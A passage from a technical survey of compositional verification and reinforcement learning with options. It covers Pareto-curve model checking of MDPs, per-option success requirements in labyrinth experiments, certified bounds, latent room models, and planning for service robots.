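where k runs over the connections between C and D. The two terms in the second line are the reward collected in D and the reward collected in C. Loops lead to a set of linear equations instead, with one pair of unknowns for each entrance.

The running example contains a loop, because "direct" can return the robot to A. Let the reward be the number of steps. For one attempt at "direct", the exit to G has p = 0.90 and r = 0.90 × 4 = 3.6, and the return to A has p = 0.08 and r = 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. If the robot always picks "direct", the equations for reaching G are

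x = 0.90 + 0.08x

y = 3.6 + 0.8x + 0.08y

The first equation gives x = 0.978, the same probability as before. In the second, 3.6 comes from runs that succeed on the first attempt, 0.8x is the time lost on a failed attempt in runs that later succeed, and 0.08y is the time spent after the return. The solution is y = 4.76, so a successful run takes y/x = 4.87 steps on average.

These rules are exact for any number of entrances and exits if the policies are fixed. When a part has choices inside, Watanabe and colleagues keep the numbers for each policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, unless another policy does at least as well on every number. They point out that the condition used by Junges and Spaan limits each part to one exit in practice. This criticism is fair for parts with choices inside, but it doesn't affect options with fixed policies.

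The Python program CompMDP solved a patrol model with 10^8 states in 21 seconds. The model consists of tasks, rooms, floors and buildings, with many identical copies. When its developers gave the copies different names, so that the program had three times as many components to analyse, the time rose to 83 seconds. Most of the gain in speed therefore comes from repetition. CompMDP requires the copies to be identical, whereas the templates of Junges and Spaan can cover blocks with different probabilities.

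CompMDP's running time depends heavily on the size of the parts. One test model sends 50 batches of 100 packets and has 250,000 states. On four versions of it, PRISM took 56 to 65 seconds, while CompMDP took 1 to 3 seconds when it treated each batch as one part. When the researchers divided the model down to single states, CompMDP failed to finish within 20 minutes. They found that the best degree of division usually lies between the extremes and isn't known beforehand.

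### Keeping several trade-offs between exits

Keeping every useful policy soon becomes impractical, because even a modest room can have more policies than any computer could list. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to keep only a few of them.

In one example, a room has two doors and the robot can follow either of two policies. The first policy reaches the first door with probability 0.2 and the second door with probability 0.4, while the second policy reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Let v1 and v2 be the probabilities of reaching the goal from behind each door. The probability of reaching the goal is then 0.2·v1 + 0.4·v2 under the first policy and 0.3·v1 + 0.1·v2 under the second. The second policy is better only if v1 is more than three times v2, so choosing between them requires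 information about what lies beyond the room.

The rest of the building affects this choice only through v1 and v2, which act as weights on the doors, so we can discard any policy that isn't best for some set of weights. The results of the remaining policies and of random mixtures of them form a Pareto curve, on which making one exit more likely always makes another less likely.

To approximate the curve for a room, the algorithm picks a set of weights and finds the best policy for them with an ordinary reachability calculation. This policy gives a point that the robot can achieve. The algorithm can also rule out everything beyond a straight line through that point, because no policy does better for those weights. It tries more weights until the achievable region and the region not yet ruled out differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

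Watanabe and colleagues then replace the room with a small "shortcut" MDP. Each entrance gets one action for every corner point of the curve. That action leads to the exits with the probabilities given by the point, and any remaining probability goes to a dead end. The program joins these models and repeats the process for larger and larger parts. The achievable points give a lower bound on the final probability, and the corners of the outer region give an upper bound.

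The achievable corner points are especially useful for designing options because each one corresponds to an option whose internal policy is the best for some set of weights. A coarse model built from all the corner points of an exact curve never misses the best behaviour in the flat model, whereas one built from hand-made options may miss it. If the curves are approximate, the gap between the two bounds limits how far the coarse model can fall short of that behaviour.

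A small error in an option's outcome probabilities can cause a large error in the overall probability of success. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.001 and 0.009, and returns the robot to the start with probability 0.99. If the robot keeps trying, its total probability of success is between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so an uncertainty of 0.008 has grown to 0.8. "Direct" returns to A with probability 0.08, so repeating it would multiply an error in its chance of success by only 1.09. Some errors have no effect, such as those about a room that the best policy never enters.

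The 2024 experiments compared the Pareto method with a flat check in Storm, under a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. All the rooms in the table are grids with holes that the robot can't leave. Big rooms measure 101 by 101 cells and small ones 7 by 7. The Pareto method's times are for a tolerance of 0.0001 in each part.

| Model | Flat states | Flat check | Pareto method |
|---|---|---|---|
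| Chain of 10 big rooms | 110,000 | 1 s | 22 s |
| Chain of 2,000 big rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 22 s |
| 250 × 250 big rooms, one-way doors | 660 million | out of memory | 141 s |
| 10 × 10 big rooms, two-way doors | 1.1 million | 76 s | over 15 min |
| 100 × 100 small rooms, two-way doors | 850,000 | 19 s | over 15 min |

The method does very well on long chains and on grids with one-way doors, where the same few kinds of room occur thousands of times. It fails on grids with two-way doors, even when a flat check finishes in 19 seconds. A room in the middle of such a grid has four exits, and the researchers report that computing the curves is hard with more than three. This is a serious weakness for robotics, since most real doors work in both directions.

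For the 250 by 250 grid of big rooms, the final bounds differ by only 3 × 10^-24. This is weak evidence of relative accuracy, because the robot has to cross at least 499 rooms with holes in them, so its probability of arriving is presumably tiny too. The results for a grid of the same size made of dice games are more informative. With a tolerance of 0.01 per part, the final bounds were 0 and 1, which rule out nothing. With a tolerance of 0.0001, they differed by 0.0007.

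Options with fixed policies avoid this difficulty, because each Pareto curve is then a single point for each entrance and joining the parts only requires solving linear equations. The curves are worth computing when the modeller wants to find out which options to build, or wants a bound that also covers robots that don't keep to the chosen options.

### What the modeller has to provide

These methods require somebody to divide the system into parts. Junges and Spaan's method takes one program for the macro-MDP and another for the template, and they list automatic detection of blocks as future work. Watanabe and colleagues hope to extract string diagrams from ordinary PRISM programs, but for now the modeller has to construct them.

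The prototypes also cover fewer cases than the theory. LEVEL-UP accepts only blocks with one or two successors, so it couldn't take "direct", which can end in G, A or X. Making the crash a separate final state doesn't help, because that state is one of the three successors. A modeller with options like this would have to write the enumeration step, which is not hard.

None of these programs computes everything needed to check a deadline. LEVEL-UP and CompMDP work with expected rewards and probabilities of reaching an exit. The Pareto method so far handles only the exit probabilities and leaves time limits to future work. The recursion for the joint distribution also works block by block, so the model can still be divided when checking deadlines, but the published run times don't apply to that computation.

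The most important requirement is the flat model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For a network protocol or a board game, these probabilities come from the rules. For a robot on a wet floor, somebody has to measure or guess them. If the flat model leaves out the loose cable near the door, "detour" will look safe in every one of these methods. The internal policy can be a trained neural network, because a program can query the network in every state of the block.

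## The case for setting each option a probability it must meet

A team that trains its options by reinforcement learning often has a simulator but no table of transition probabilities. It also has to decide, before training any option, how reliable each one must be. Some researchers therefore build the coarse model first and treat its success probabilities as unknowns. They then calculate which values would make the whole task succeed often enough and use them as training targets.

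*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended it to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Their main example is a labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava. Each option crosses one room. The agent must have at least a 0.95 probability of getting from the top left corner to the bottom left without touching lava.

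### Turning an option into a requirement

The designer gives each option a set of entry states, a set of exit states that count as success, and a time limit. Training supplies the internal policy. Option c meets its requirement if, from every entry state, it reaches an exit state within its time limit with probability at least p_c.

Any option that can start in one of another option's exit states must also be able to start in all the others. The exit state in which an option succeeds then never affects which options can come next, so the designer can merge its exit states into one coarse state. In the labyrinth, a doorway is one coarse state, even if the agent can stand in several positions there and face several directions.

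The result is a parametric MDP whose parameters are the p_c. Choosing option c leads to the coarse state at its exit with probability p_c, and to a single failure state with probability 1 − p_c. Touching lava and running out of time both count as failure.

### Why meeting every requirement is enough

Neary and colleagues prove that if every option meets its requirement from every entry state, the real system is at least as likely to reach the target as the coarse model predicts. This holds for any policy over options.

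The probability of a path through the coarse model that ends at the goal is the product of the p_c along it and the probabilities with which the policy picks those options. Many step-by-step paths through the real labyrinth correspond to this one coarse path, and the proof shows by induction that together they are at least as likely.

Suppose this is true up to the moment when option c starts. The agent is then in one of c's entry states, with some unknown distribution α(s). If σ_c(s) is the probability that c succeeds from s, the overall probability that it succeeds is

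Σ α(s) · σ_c(s) ≥ p_c, summed over entry states s.

Every σ_c(s) is at least p_c, so their weighted average is too, whatever α is. The claim therefore also holds for the path with c added. Different coarse paths correspond to different real paths, so adding up the probabilities of all the coarse paths that reach the goal counts no real path twice.

The worst-case requirement lets a team train the options separately. The distribution α depends on where the earlier options tend to finish, and therefore on policies that may not exist yet or may change with retraining. Because the bound holds for every α, the team can replace the option for one room without testing the others again.

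### Dividing 0.95 among the options

Many sets of requirements would give an overall probability of 0.95. Neary and colleagues look for the set with the smallest sum. Let x(s, c) be the expected number of times that the system starts option c in coarse state s. They minimise Σ p_c subject to two conditions:

Σ x(s, c) = 1[s is the start] + Σ x(s', c') · p_c' for every s other than goal and failure

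Σ x(s', c') · p_c' ≥ 0.95

In the first condition, the left-hand sum runs over the options that can start in s, and the right-hand sum runs over the options that lead to s. The condition means that the system leaves each state as often as it arrives there. The second condition is the requirement on the whole task, since its sum runs over the options that lead to the goal. The problem is harder than a linear programme because the unknowns x and p_c multiply each other. The researchers use Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that can still find the global optimum. The solution also gives the policy over options, which picks c in s with probability proportional to x(s, c).

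For a single route of n options, the p_c have to multiply to 0.95, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Each option then needs 0.95^(1/n), which is 0.987 for four options and 0.990 for five. Options off the route need 0. The sum is therefore 3.95 for a four-option route and 4.95 for a five-option route, so the calculation favours the route with the fewest options before training begins, when it includes no information about which rooms are hard.

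### Revising the requirements when training falls short

That information comes from training, which Neary and colleagues organise as a loop:

1. Solve the optimisation problem to get the current requirements.
2. Train the option with the largest gap between its required and measured success probability.
3. Run this option from its entry states to measure its success probability again.
4. Find the best policy over options for the measured values, and stop if the predicted probability of success is high enough.

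From the second round on, the problem has extra constraints. An option's requirement can't be lower than its measured success probability, because there is no point in requiring less than it already achieves. Once an option has used up its training budget, its requirement can't be higher than the measured value either. If that value is too low, the solution has to set higher requirements for other options or take a different route.

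The loop always ends, either because the prediction reaches the target or because the budgets run out and no solution remains. In the second case, the designer can increase the budgets, divide the task more finely or accept a lower probability of success.

### The labyrinth experiments

The first labyrinth is a grid with 1,600 states, each a position and a heading. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of another action. Each of the twelve options, numbered 0 to 11, has a small neural network as its policy. An option trains in rounds of 50,000 steps, up to a total of 500,000. After each round, the researchers ran the option 300 times from randomly chosen entry states.

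The table shows the required probabilities at two points in training, rounded to two decimals.

| Option | After 600,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 2, 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 |

The first plan was to go straight down through the lava rooms with options 0, 4, 5 and 9. Option 4, which crosses the upper lava room, needed to succeed with probability 0.97. Because the agent sometimes slips, it had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out, 800,000 steps into the whole training run. Any route that uses option 4 succeeds with probability at most 0.88, so the plan changed to options 1, 3, 8, 10 and 11, which avoid the lava rooms and needed 0.99 each. When these had trained enough, the predicted probability of success rose above 0.95.

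Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that sees only a small image of its immediate surroundings. Option 4 reached 0.94 this time, which gave a predicted probability of 0.91 for the whole task. The plan changed in the same way. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball through a labyrinth in a physics simulator, and the options met the target after 450,000 training steps.

A single policy for the whole grid labyrinth needed about 30 million steps, compared with less than 2 million for the options. In the ball version, a single policy still failed after more than 13 million steps. The researchers call the grid comparison unfair because the designer had already specified each room's entrances and exits for the options.

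The ball experiments also tested whether options trained for one task can be reused in another. The researchers built four labyrinths by rearranging the same six rooms. They trained three options for the first labyrinth, then reused two of them in the second and trained one more. By the fourth labyrinth, they had already trained every option they needed. Before the system had taken any steps there, the coarse model predicted that it would meet the 0.95 requirement.

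### Requirements for teams of agents

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies the same idea to teams whose members have different abilities. Each subtask has a contract that includes a time limit and a required probability of success from the worst entry state. Any agent that meets the contract can do the subtask, so the optimisation now assigns agents to subtasks as well as setting the requirements.

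In the test maze, a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess and press plates that open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king pressed the first plate in only 1% of its test runs and reached the throne from the last gate in 55%. The required probabilities were 0.97 or higher. The plan switched to another route, and the knight later took over two subtasks on that route. One completed run is the only evidence that the final team works in this maze. On three other tasks, with five training runs each, the trained teams succeeded in all of their final tests.

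The overall target in these experiments is a share of the best possible discounted return instead of a probability of success. This substitute is safe here because no route earns more than the shortest one. In the coarse model, a team that achieves 95% of the best return therefore also completes the task with probability at least 0.95.

### Whether the options really met their requirements

The theorem is sound, but none of these experiments establishes its premise, a lower bound on the option's success probability that holds from every entry state. The 300 runs start from randomly chosen entry states, so they estimate an average. Suppose an option has ten entry states and succeeds with probability 1 from nine of them and 0.9 from the tenth. Its average is 0.99, so it would probably pass a requirement of 0.99. But if the previous option always ends in the tenth state, the option succeeds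 with probability 0.9.

A worst-case bound matters most when a team reuses an option. In the ball experiments, an entry state is any position within half a metre of a given point, at any speed up to half a metre per second. A ball that arrives from a different neighbouring room may be moving faster or be further to one side. A worst-case bound would cover this change, but an average over random starts may not.

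The measured probabilities also have sampling error. Neary and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, could be used to calculate a confidence interval from the test runs. If an option's measured probability is 0.99 over 300 runs, the bound implies with 95% confidence only that the true probability is above about 0.92.

The extra constraints can also make the requirements too lenient. Options 5 and 9 have a requirement of 1.00 in the table, presumably because they succeeded in all or nearly all of their test runs. Because they are counted as almost perfect, options 0 and 4 need a success probability of only 0.97. If options 5 and 9 actually succeed with probability 0.99, a route predicted to succeed with probability 0.95 succeeds with probability about 0.93.

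None of this did visible harm in the labyrinths, where the predicted probability of success stayed close to the measured success rate of the whole system throughout training. The estimates were good enough to decide which option to train next. But checking the predictions required running the whole system, and a guarantee is most valuable to someone who can't do that. Klukas and Neary used 128 test runs per option. They say that the results are not certified lower bounds, and that certification would need bounds that hold uniformly over the entry states.

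### What the time limits add

The time limits make each requirement testable, because every test run ends in success or failure. Without them, an option that was still moving the agent around the room after a million steps would have neither succeeded nor failed.

Setting each option a probability it must meet also gives a deadline guarantee without further analysis, because the proof counts only runs in which every option finishes within its time limit. If a route consists of three options with limits of 20 steps each, the system reaches the target within 60 steps with at least the probability that the coarse model predicts.

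This guarantee is crude because the model does not contain the joint distribution of outcome and duration. If the three options usually take 8 steps each, the system will usually arrive within about 24 steps, but the coarse model can't be used to check a deadline of 30. It also can't account for a quick crossing of one room making up for a slow crossing of the previous one.

### How loose the bound can be

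In the running example, repeating "detour" reaches G with probability 0.999. But the model of Neary and colleagues counts a return to A as a failure, so the best lower bound it gives is 0.95, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The robot therefore meets a requirement of 0.97, but the bound is too low to prove it.

The designer can fix this by putting the second attempt inside the option. "Detour, and detour again after a return", with a limit of 32 steps, succeeds with probability 0.997. Making A a second exit of "detour" wouldn't work, because the framework requires an option's exit states to be either exactly the target or entirely outside it.

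The single failure state causes a similar loss. The model can show only that the robot crashes during "detour" with probability at most 0.05, which is fifty times the true probability of 0.001. If the safety requirement concerns crashes and not delays, the designer should set a separate limit on each option's crash probability.

Multiplying the worst-case probabilities of options along a route also loosens the bound. Suppose each of five options succeeds with probability 0.99 from the states where it usually starts, but 0.95 from one state where it almost never starts. The route succeeds with probability of about 0.95, but the bound is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (2022) multiplies guarantees for connected subsystems rather than for options in sequence, and also describes the resulting bound as conservative.

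A loose lower bound is still safe to rely on, but if it falls below the requirement, the designer can't tell whether the system is too unreliable or the bound is too weak.

### Certificates instead of test runs

A proof that an option meets its requirement would remove the dependence on test runs. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train each option together with such a proof. They start from a graph whose points are regions of the state space and whose edges are tasks, such as "get from this region to that one without hitting a wall". Each edge has its own neural network policy.

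The proof for an edge is a function V that gives every state a non-negative number. It has to satisfy these conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every entry state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- V never falls below some fixed positive number outside the target.
- Outside the target, as long as V is no higher than λ, its expected value after the next step is at most γ times its present value, where γ is below 1.

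Since V shrinks on average, the probability that it ever climbs from 1 to λ is at most 1/λ. V has a positive minimum outside the target, so it can't keep shrinking there forever. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

Žikelić and colleagues tighten this bound. If V can rise by only a limited amount per step, it needs at least N steps to reach λ, and its expected value shrinks by a factor of γ at each step. The bound becomes 1 − γ^N/λ. In an example with λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, this raises the guaranteed probability from 0.99 to 0.9987.

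These certificates hold from every entry state, as the theorem of Neary and colleagues requires. Their test runs don't establish this. But the modeller must know the equation that governs the system and the distribution of its random disturbances. The state space must also be bounded and the equation continuous.

For each edge, the method searches for the highest probability it can certify, rather than setting each option a requirement in advance. It then multiplies these probabilities along each path, keeps the best path to each region and stops extending any path whose product falls below the overall requirement.

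In the test, an agent had to cross a square floor of nine rooms from one corner room to the opposite one, while random noise disturbed every movement. A single policy trained for the whole task had no guarantee and sometimes hit a wall. With a limit of four hours per edge, the researchers certified nine shorter tasks, with guaranteed probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best path had three options, with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and the guarantee for the whole task was 33.0%.

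None of the trajectories the researchers plotted for these three policies hits a wall, so the true probability is presumably much higher than 33%. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee tight bounds. To prove a requirement of 0.95 with three equally good options, each would need a certificate for 98.3%, far above anything in this experiment.

| | Neary and colleagues | Žikelić and colleagues |
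|---|---|---|
| What the modeller needs | A simulator, and each option's entry and exit states | The system's equation and the distribution of its noise |
| Evidence for each option | 300 test runs | A mathematical certificate |
| Entry states covered | An average over random ones | All of them |
| Time limit | One for each option | None |
| Result for the whole task | Above 0.95, estimated | At least 0.33, proved |

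A certificate is valid only for the system it was written for, so a new floor surface or a worn wheel could invalidate it. *VeRecycle* (2025) avoids starting again when the change affects only a known part of the state space. For each option, it calculates what probability the old certificate still guarantees, whatever the change within that part. It then searches the graph again for the path with the best overall guarantee. In its nine-room example, this is no longer the robot's original path. The options need no retraining for this step, and the new probabilities show which options are worth repairing.

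## The case for measuring trained options from sample runs

The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues require the equation that governs the system, which nobody has for a robot that steers by camera through a building full of people. Such a robot's options are usually neural networks, and the practical way to measure how often they succeed is to run them in a simulator or on the robot.

The main advantage of measuring options from real runs is that the runs include whatever is in the building. If a loose cable trips the robot once in fifty attempts, this will eventually appear in the log. Simulated runs are a weaker source because a simulator contains only what somebody programmed. With either source, the probabilities in the coarse model are estimates for the conditions in which the runs took place.

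### Counting successes

The simplest way to measure a trained option is to run it several times and count the successes. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (2019) describes a system that connects waypoints in a building into a graph and uses a trained policy to drive from one waypoint to the next. Each edge is in effect an option. The system runs the policy between two waypoints several times and adds the edge only if the share of successful runs reaches a threshold.

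If every run succeeds, the paper gives the edge a success probability of 95.5%, not 100%. If 90% succeed, it gives 86.3%. Both figures match Laplace's rule of succession for 20 runs, which estimates a probability as (successes + 1) / (runs + 2). A route's success probability is the product of its edges' probabilities. For a route of ten edges, this is 63% if the threshold for each edge is 100% of runs succeeding, and 23% if the threshold is 90%.

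The 0.63 figure is low because there were few runs, and the policy may be much better. After 200 runs per edge without a failure, the same rule would give 0.995 per edge and 0.95 for the route. Good edges also take the most runs to measure, because the program must complete all the runs before accepting an edge. Shorter edges succeed more often and may need fewer runs each, but a route then needs more edges.

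### A map of rooms

Counting gives one number for each option, which depends on where the test runs started. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) instead learn a small model of each room that a program can analyse exactly.

The motivating example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. Modelling how it interacts with forklifts and workers is infeasible, but drawing a map of the rooms is easy. Each room is an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, and the designer needs only a simulator of it. A state includes the positions of the robot and the moving obstacles.

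For each exit of each room, the designer trains one policy to leave through that exit without entering a bad state. When the robot enters a room, a planner chooses an exit, and the policy for that exit runs until the robot leaves the room. These policies are options, and the planner is a policy over options.

An entrance function gives the distribution of starting states for each door the robot can enter through. For example, a robot that comes in from the left may always appear in the same cell, while the forklift could be anywhere in the room.

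### Training a policy and a small model together

A room with moving obstacles has too many states to list, and even more if the robot sees it through a camera. Delgrange and colleagues therefore train a neural network φ that assigns every state s to one of a limited number of latent states, φ(s). They also learn the transition probabilities between latent states, which gives a small MDP called the latent model.

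The policy takes only the latent state as input, so it treats two real states the same if φ assigns them to the same latent state. The same policy can therefore run both in the real room and in the latent model, where a program can compute how well it performs.

Earlier methods first trained a policy and then extracted a small model from it. Here the two develop together, in a loop with three steps:

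1. Convert the current state into a latent state, usually take the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, and store what happens.
2. Adjust φ and the latent transition probabilities to fit the stored transitions better.
3. Update the estimated values of the actions with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns how much future reward each action leads to.

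The method assumes that φ never puts a bad state in the same latent state as a safe one, or a target state in the same latent state as any other. If this assumption fails, the latent model could hide a collision, just as a coarse path can when it leaves out a hazardous cell.

### How wrong the latent model can be

For a given state and action, the real room and the latent model each give a distribution over the next latent state. The room's distribution comes from applying φ to the state that follows. The transition loss L is the total variation distance between the two distributions, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs for a long time.

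Delgrange and colleagues measure performance by a discounted value, in which reaching the target after k steps without entering a bad state counts as γ^k. Let V be a state's value in the real room and V̄ its value in the latent model. Averaged over the states that the policy visits,

|V − V̄| ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

Roughly, the two models differ with probability L at each step, and a difference at step k can change the value by at most γ^k. Summing these maximum changes over all steps from k = 1 gives γ / (1 − γ).

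The modeller usually wants the error at the start of a run, which could be much larger than the average error. The bound on this error is L / (ξ(1 − γ)), where ξ is the share of time steps at which the simulation restarts. Since 1/ξ is the average length of a run, runs of 100 steps make the bound about 100 times L / (1 − γ).

The transition loss L can't be calculated directly because the real room's probabilities are unknown. The researchers therefore simulate many transitions and record the probability the latent model gave to each next latent state that occurred. Their estimate of L is one minus the average of these probabilities. With about 15,000 transitions, the true L is below this estimate plus 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee because it gives both a margin of error and a level of confidence. Bounding the average gap in value with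 the same margin and confidence takes about 150 million transitions at γ = 0.99.

Another weakness of this estimate, which more data can't remove, is that it can be large even for an excellent latent model if obstacles in the room move at random. According to the proof, the estimate approximates an upper bound on L, not L itself. Suppose an obstacle moves left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the latent model reproduces this perfectly. The true loss is 0, but the latent model assigns a probability of only 0.5 to whichever move occurs, so the estimate is 0.5.

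The estimates in the experiments are large, ranging from 0.48 to 0.78 for the four policies in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 for the four in the video game Doom. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the average error in value is 99 times the estimate, which is at least 31 in every case. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so these bounds are uninformative. A useful bound of 0.05 would need an estimated loss of about 0.0005, which means predicting the next latent state almost with certainty.

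The theorems still establish that the latent values approach the real ones as the loss goes to zero. But for these policies, the only evidence that the predictions are accurate comes from comparing them with actual runs.

### Planning with the estimated values

The planner works on a much smaller MDP, whose states record which room the robot has just entered and from which neighbouring room. An action is a choice of exit d. It succeeds with probability

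Σ I(s | door) · V_d(s), summed over entry states s,

where I(s | door) is the probability of starting in s after coming through that door, and V_d(s) is the discounted value of the policy for exit d. The remaining probability leads to a single failure state, which covers collisions and time-outs alike. A map of three by three rooms with a door between every pair of neighbours needs only about 25 states, however large the rooms are.

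The state includes the door because, as in the four rooms, the odds of a successful crossing depend on the door. Delgrange and colleagues prove that a planner that remembers only the last door can do as well as any other planner with the same room policies. Their proof assumes that the distribution of starting states depends only on the door, an assumption examined later.

They also prove that this small MDP gives the same discounted value as the full model. If the robot crosses one room in three steps and the next in three more, the two discounts of γ^3 multiply to γ^6, the correct discount for the whole journey. The researchers present this as an advantage over options, because the planner's model is an ordinary MDP rather than a semi-Markov one. But discounted values are not enough to check a deadline.

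In practice, the real values are unknown, so the program uses values computed in the latent models instead. Ordinary value iteration on the small MDP then finds the best exit for each door.

### Entrance distributions under another planner

The planner needs the entrance distributions, but the planner that would produce them does not exist during training. In the grid world, Delgrange and colleagues started each training run at an entry position chosen uniformly at random, with the obstacles placed by the simulator. The states in which the robot arrives from another room can be quite different from these starting states.

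After training the room policies, they let a random planner choose the exits and recorded the states in which the robot entered each room. They used these records to train a neural network that learns probability distributions. Using one network for all the rooms saves data, but if the random planner seldom reaches the far side of the map, the network's predictions for the rooms there are based mostly on records from elsewhere.

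The planner computed from these estimates follows different routes from the random one, so the errors measured under the random planner may not apply to it. In the worst case, the transition loss of the whole system is unrelated to the losses measured in the separate rooms. The researchers prove that the guarantees carry over under two conditions:

- The training runs in each room must cover every state that the robot keeps visiting there under the new planner.
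- The learned entrance distributions must be close to the real ones, on average over the doors and exits that the new planner uses.

The error in the value at the start is then at most

(L_I + K · L_rooms) / (ξ(1 − γ)),

where L_I is the average error in the entrance distributions and L_rooms is the average transition loss of the room policies. Both averages follow the new planner's choices.

The constant K depends on how far the entry probabilities in training differ from those under the new planner. If both use the same set of entry states, let r be the largest ratio between any entry state's two probabilities. K then contains a factor of r^n, where n is the number of states. With r = 1.1 and only 1,000 states, this factor is about 10^41. The theorem therefore shows what the training runs have to cover, but it gives no usable error for a realistic room.

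A team can avoid this factor by running the new planner for a while, recording where it enters each room, and measuring the losses again from those points. The team would have to repeat this whenever the planner changes substantially, which loses some of the benefit of training for each room separately.

### Results in the grid world and in Doom

The grid world has 9, 25 or 49 rooms, each of 20 by 20 cells. Adversaries patrol the rooms and move between them. Some move at random, some follow the walls and some chase the agent. The agent loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time, and it can pick up items that make it invulnerable for a while. Its goal is to reach a distant position before its lives run out.

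The rooms are similar enough to share one latent space, so Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies, one for each direction, instead of 36 for the nine-room grid. They used the same four policies in the larger grids without further training.

The baseline for comparison was a single DQN policy trained on the whole nine-room grid. It had three lives instead of the one given to the room policies, a time limit five times as long, and extra reward for moving closer to the goal. The policy learned to hit fewer adversaries but had difficulty reaching the goal. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the room policies come with a map and a planner, but it shows that the task is hard to learn end to end.

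The Doom environment has eight rooms, and new adversaries appear about every 60 steps. The agent sees one game frame at a time, along with its speed, angle and health. In the table, the success rate is the share of runs that reached the goal, and both values are discounted with γ = 0.99. The observed figures come from sets of 30 runs.

| Environment | Adversaries at the start | Lives | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
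|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms | 11 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms | 11 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 23 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 23 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms | 47 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | – | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | – | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | – | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

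All three predictions for Doom lie within the spread the researchers report for the observed values, even though the room policies and latent models stayed the same as the number of adversaries rose from 8 to 20.

The predictions for the grid world are poor. Delgrange and colleagues call them consistent with the observations because each lies between the observed value and the success rate, but this test is too easy to pass. In the second row, any prediction between 0.010 and 0.70 would have passed, and the actual prediction was more than forty times the observed value. For 49 rooms, the prediction was several hundred times too high.

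Most of the error in the second row seems to be in how long runs take. Since 0.99^83 is about 0.434, the predicted value is possible only if some runs in the latent model arrive within about 80 steps. In the real grid, 70% of runs succeeded, but the value was so low that the successful runs must have taken more than 400 steps on average. With three lives, the agent can continue after a time-out, which may be why its runs became so long.

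### What discounting does to a reachability claim

A discounted value is never higher than the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability of reaching the target safely, because γ^k is at most 1. So if a robot's true discounted value is at least 0.95, its reach-avoid probability is too. The value approaches this probability as γ approaches 1.

At γ = 0.99, however, the lower bound is nearly useless for long journeys. A robot that always arrives after exactly 200 steps has a value of only 0.13. In the first Doom test, the agent reached the goal in 89% of runs, but the predicted and observed values were both below 0.25, too low to show that the agent meets a requirement of even 0.5.

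Raising γ brings the value closer to the probability but makes the error bound worse. The robot that takes 200 steps has a value of 0.95 only when γ is about 0.99974, which raises the factor γ / (1 − γ) in the error bound from 99 to about 3,900.

Discounting can also favour the riskier route, as it does in the running example at γ = 0.99. Discounting the probability of a crash makes it too low, which is an error in the unsafe direction. A team that needs a reach-avoid probability should estimate each option's undiscounted outcome distribution and build the coarse model from that.

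### Service robots that learn from their own logs

Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019) avoid discounting for a similar reason in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*. They object that a discounted execution time, for instance, can be meaningless in real life. They built their planning software on PRISM, for robots that work in offices and similar buildings.

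The robot has a topological map, a graph whose nodes are places such as a desk or a charging station. Each edge has its own navigation skill. Driving down a corridor uses ordinary laser-based navigation, while passing through a narrow doorway or docking at a charger needs a special routine. These skills correspond to options, though the engineers program at least some of them by hand. Because the estimates come from logged runs, a skill can be either a neural network or a conventional program.

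As the robot moves around, it records whether each attempt succeeded and how long it took. For an edge e and a time of day t, the model stores two things learned from such records:

- the probability of each place that the robot may reach next, together with the probability of a failure from which it can't recover
- the expected time for the attempt.

The first benefit of measuring trained options from sample runs is an outcome distribution that includes wrong turns. If a robot heading for the kitchen sometimes ends up at the printer, the model includes that outcome and the policy has an action for it. By contrast, the rooms model of Delgrange and colleagues has only two outcomes, success and failure.

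Each skill controls its own retries and reports failure only when it will not try again during the current task. The planner can then look for another way. Before driving through a door that may be closed, the robot must perform another action, such as checking that the door is open or waiting for someone to open it.

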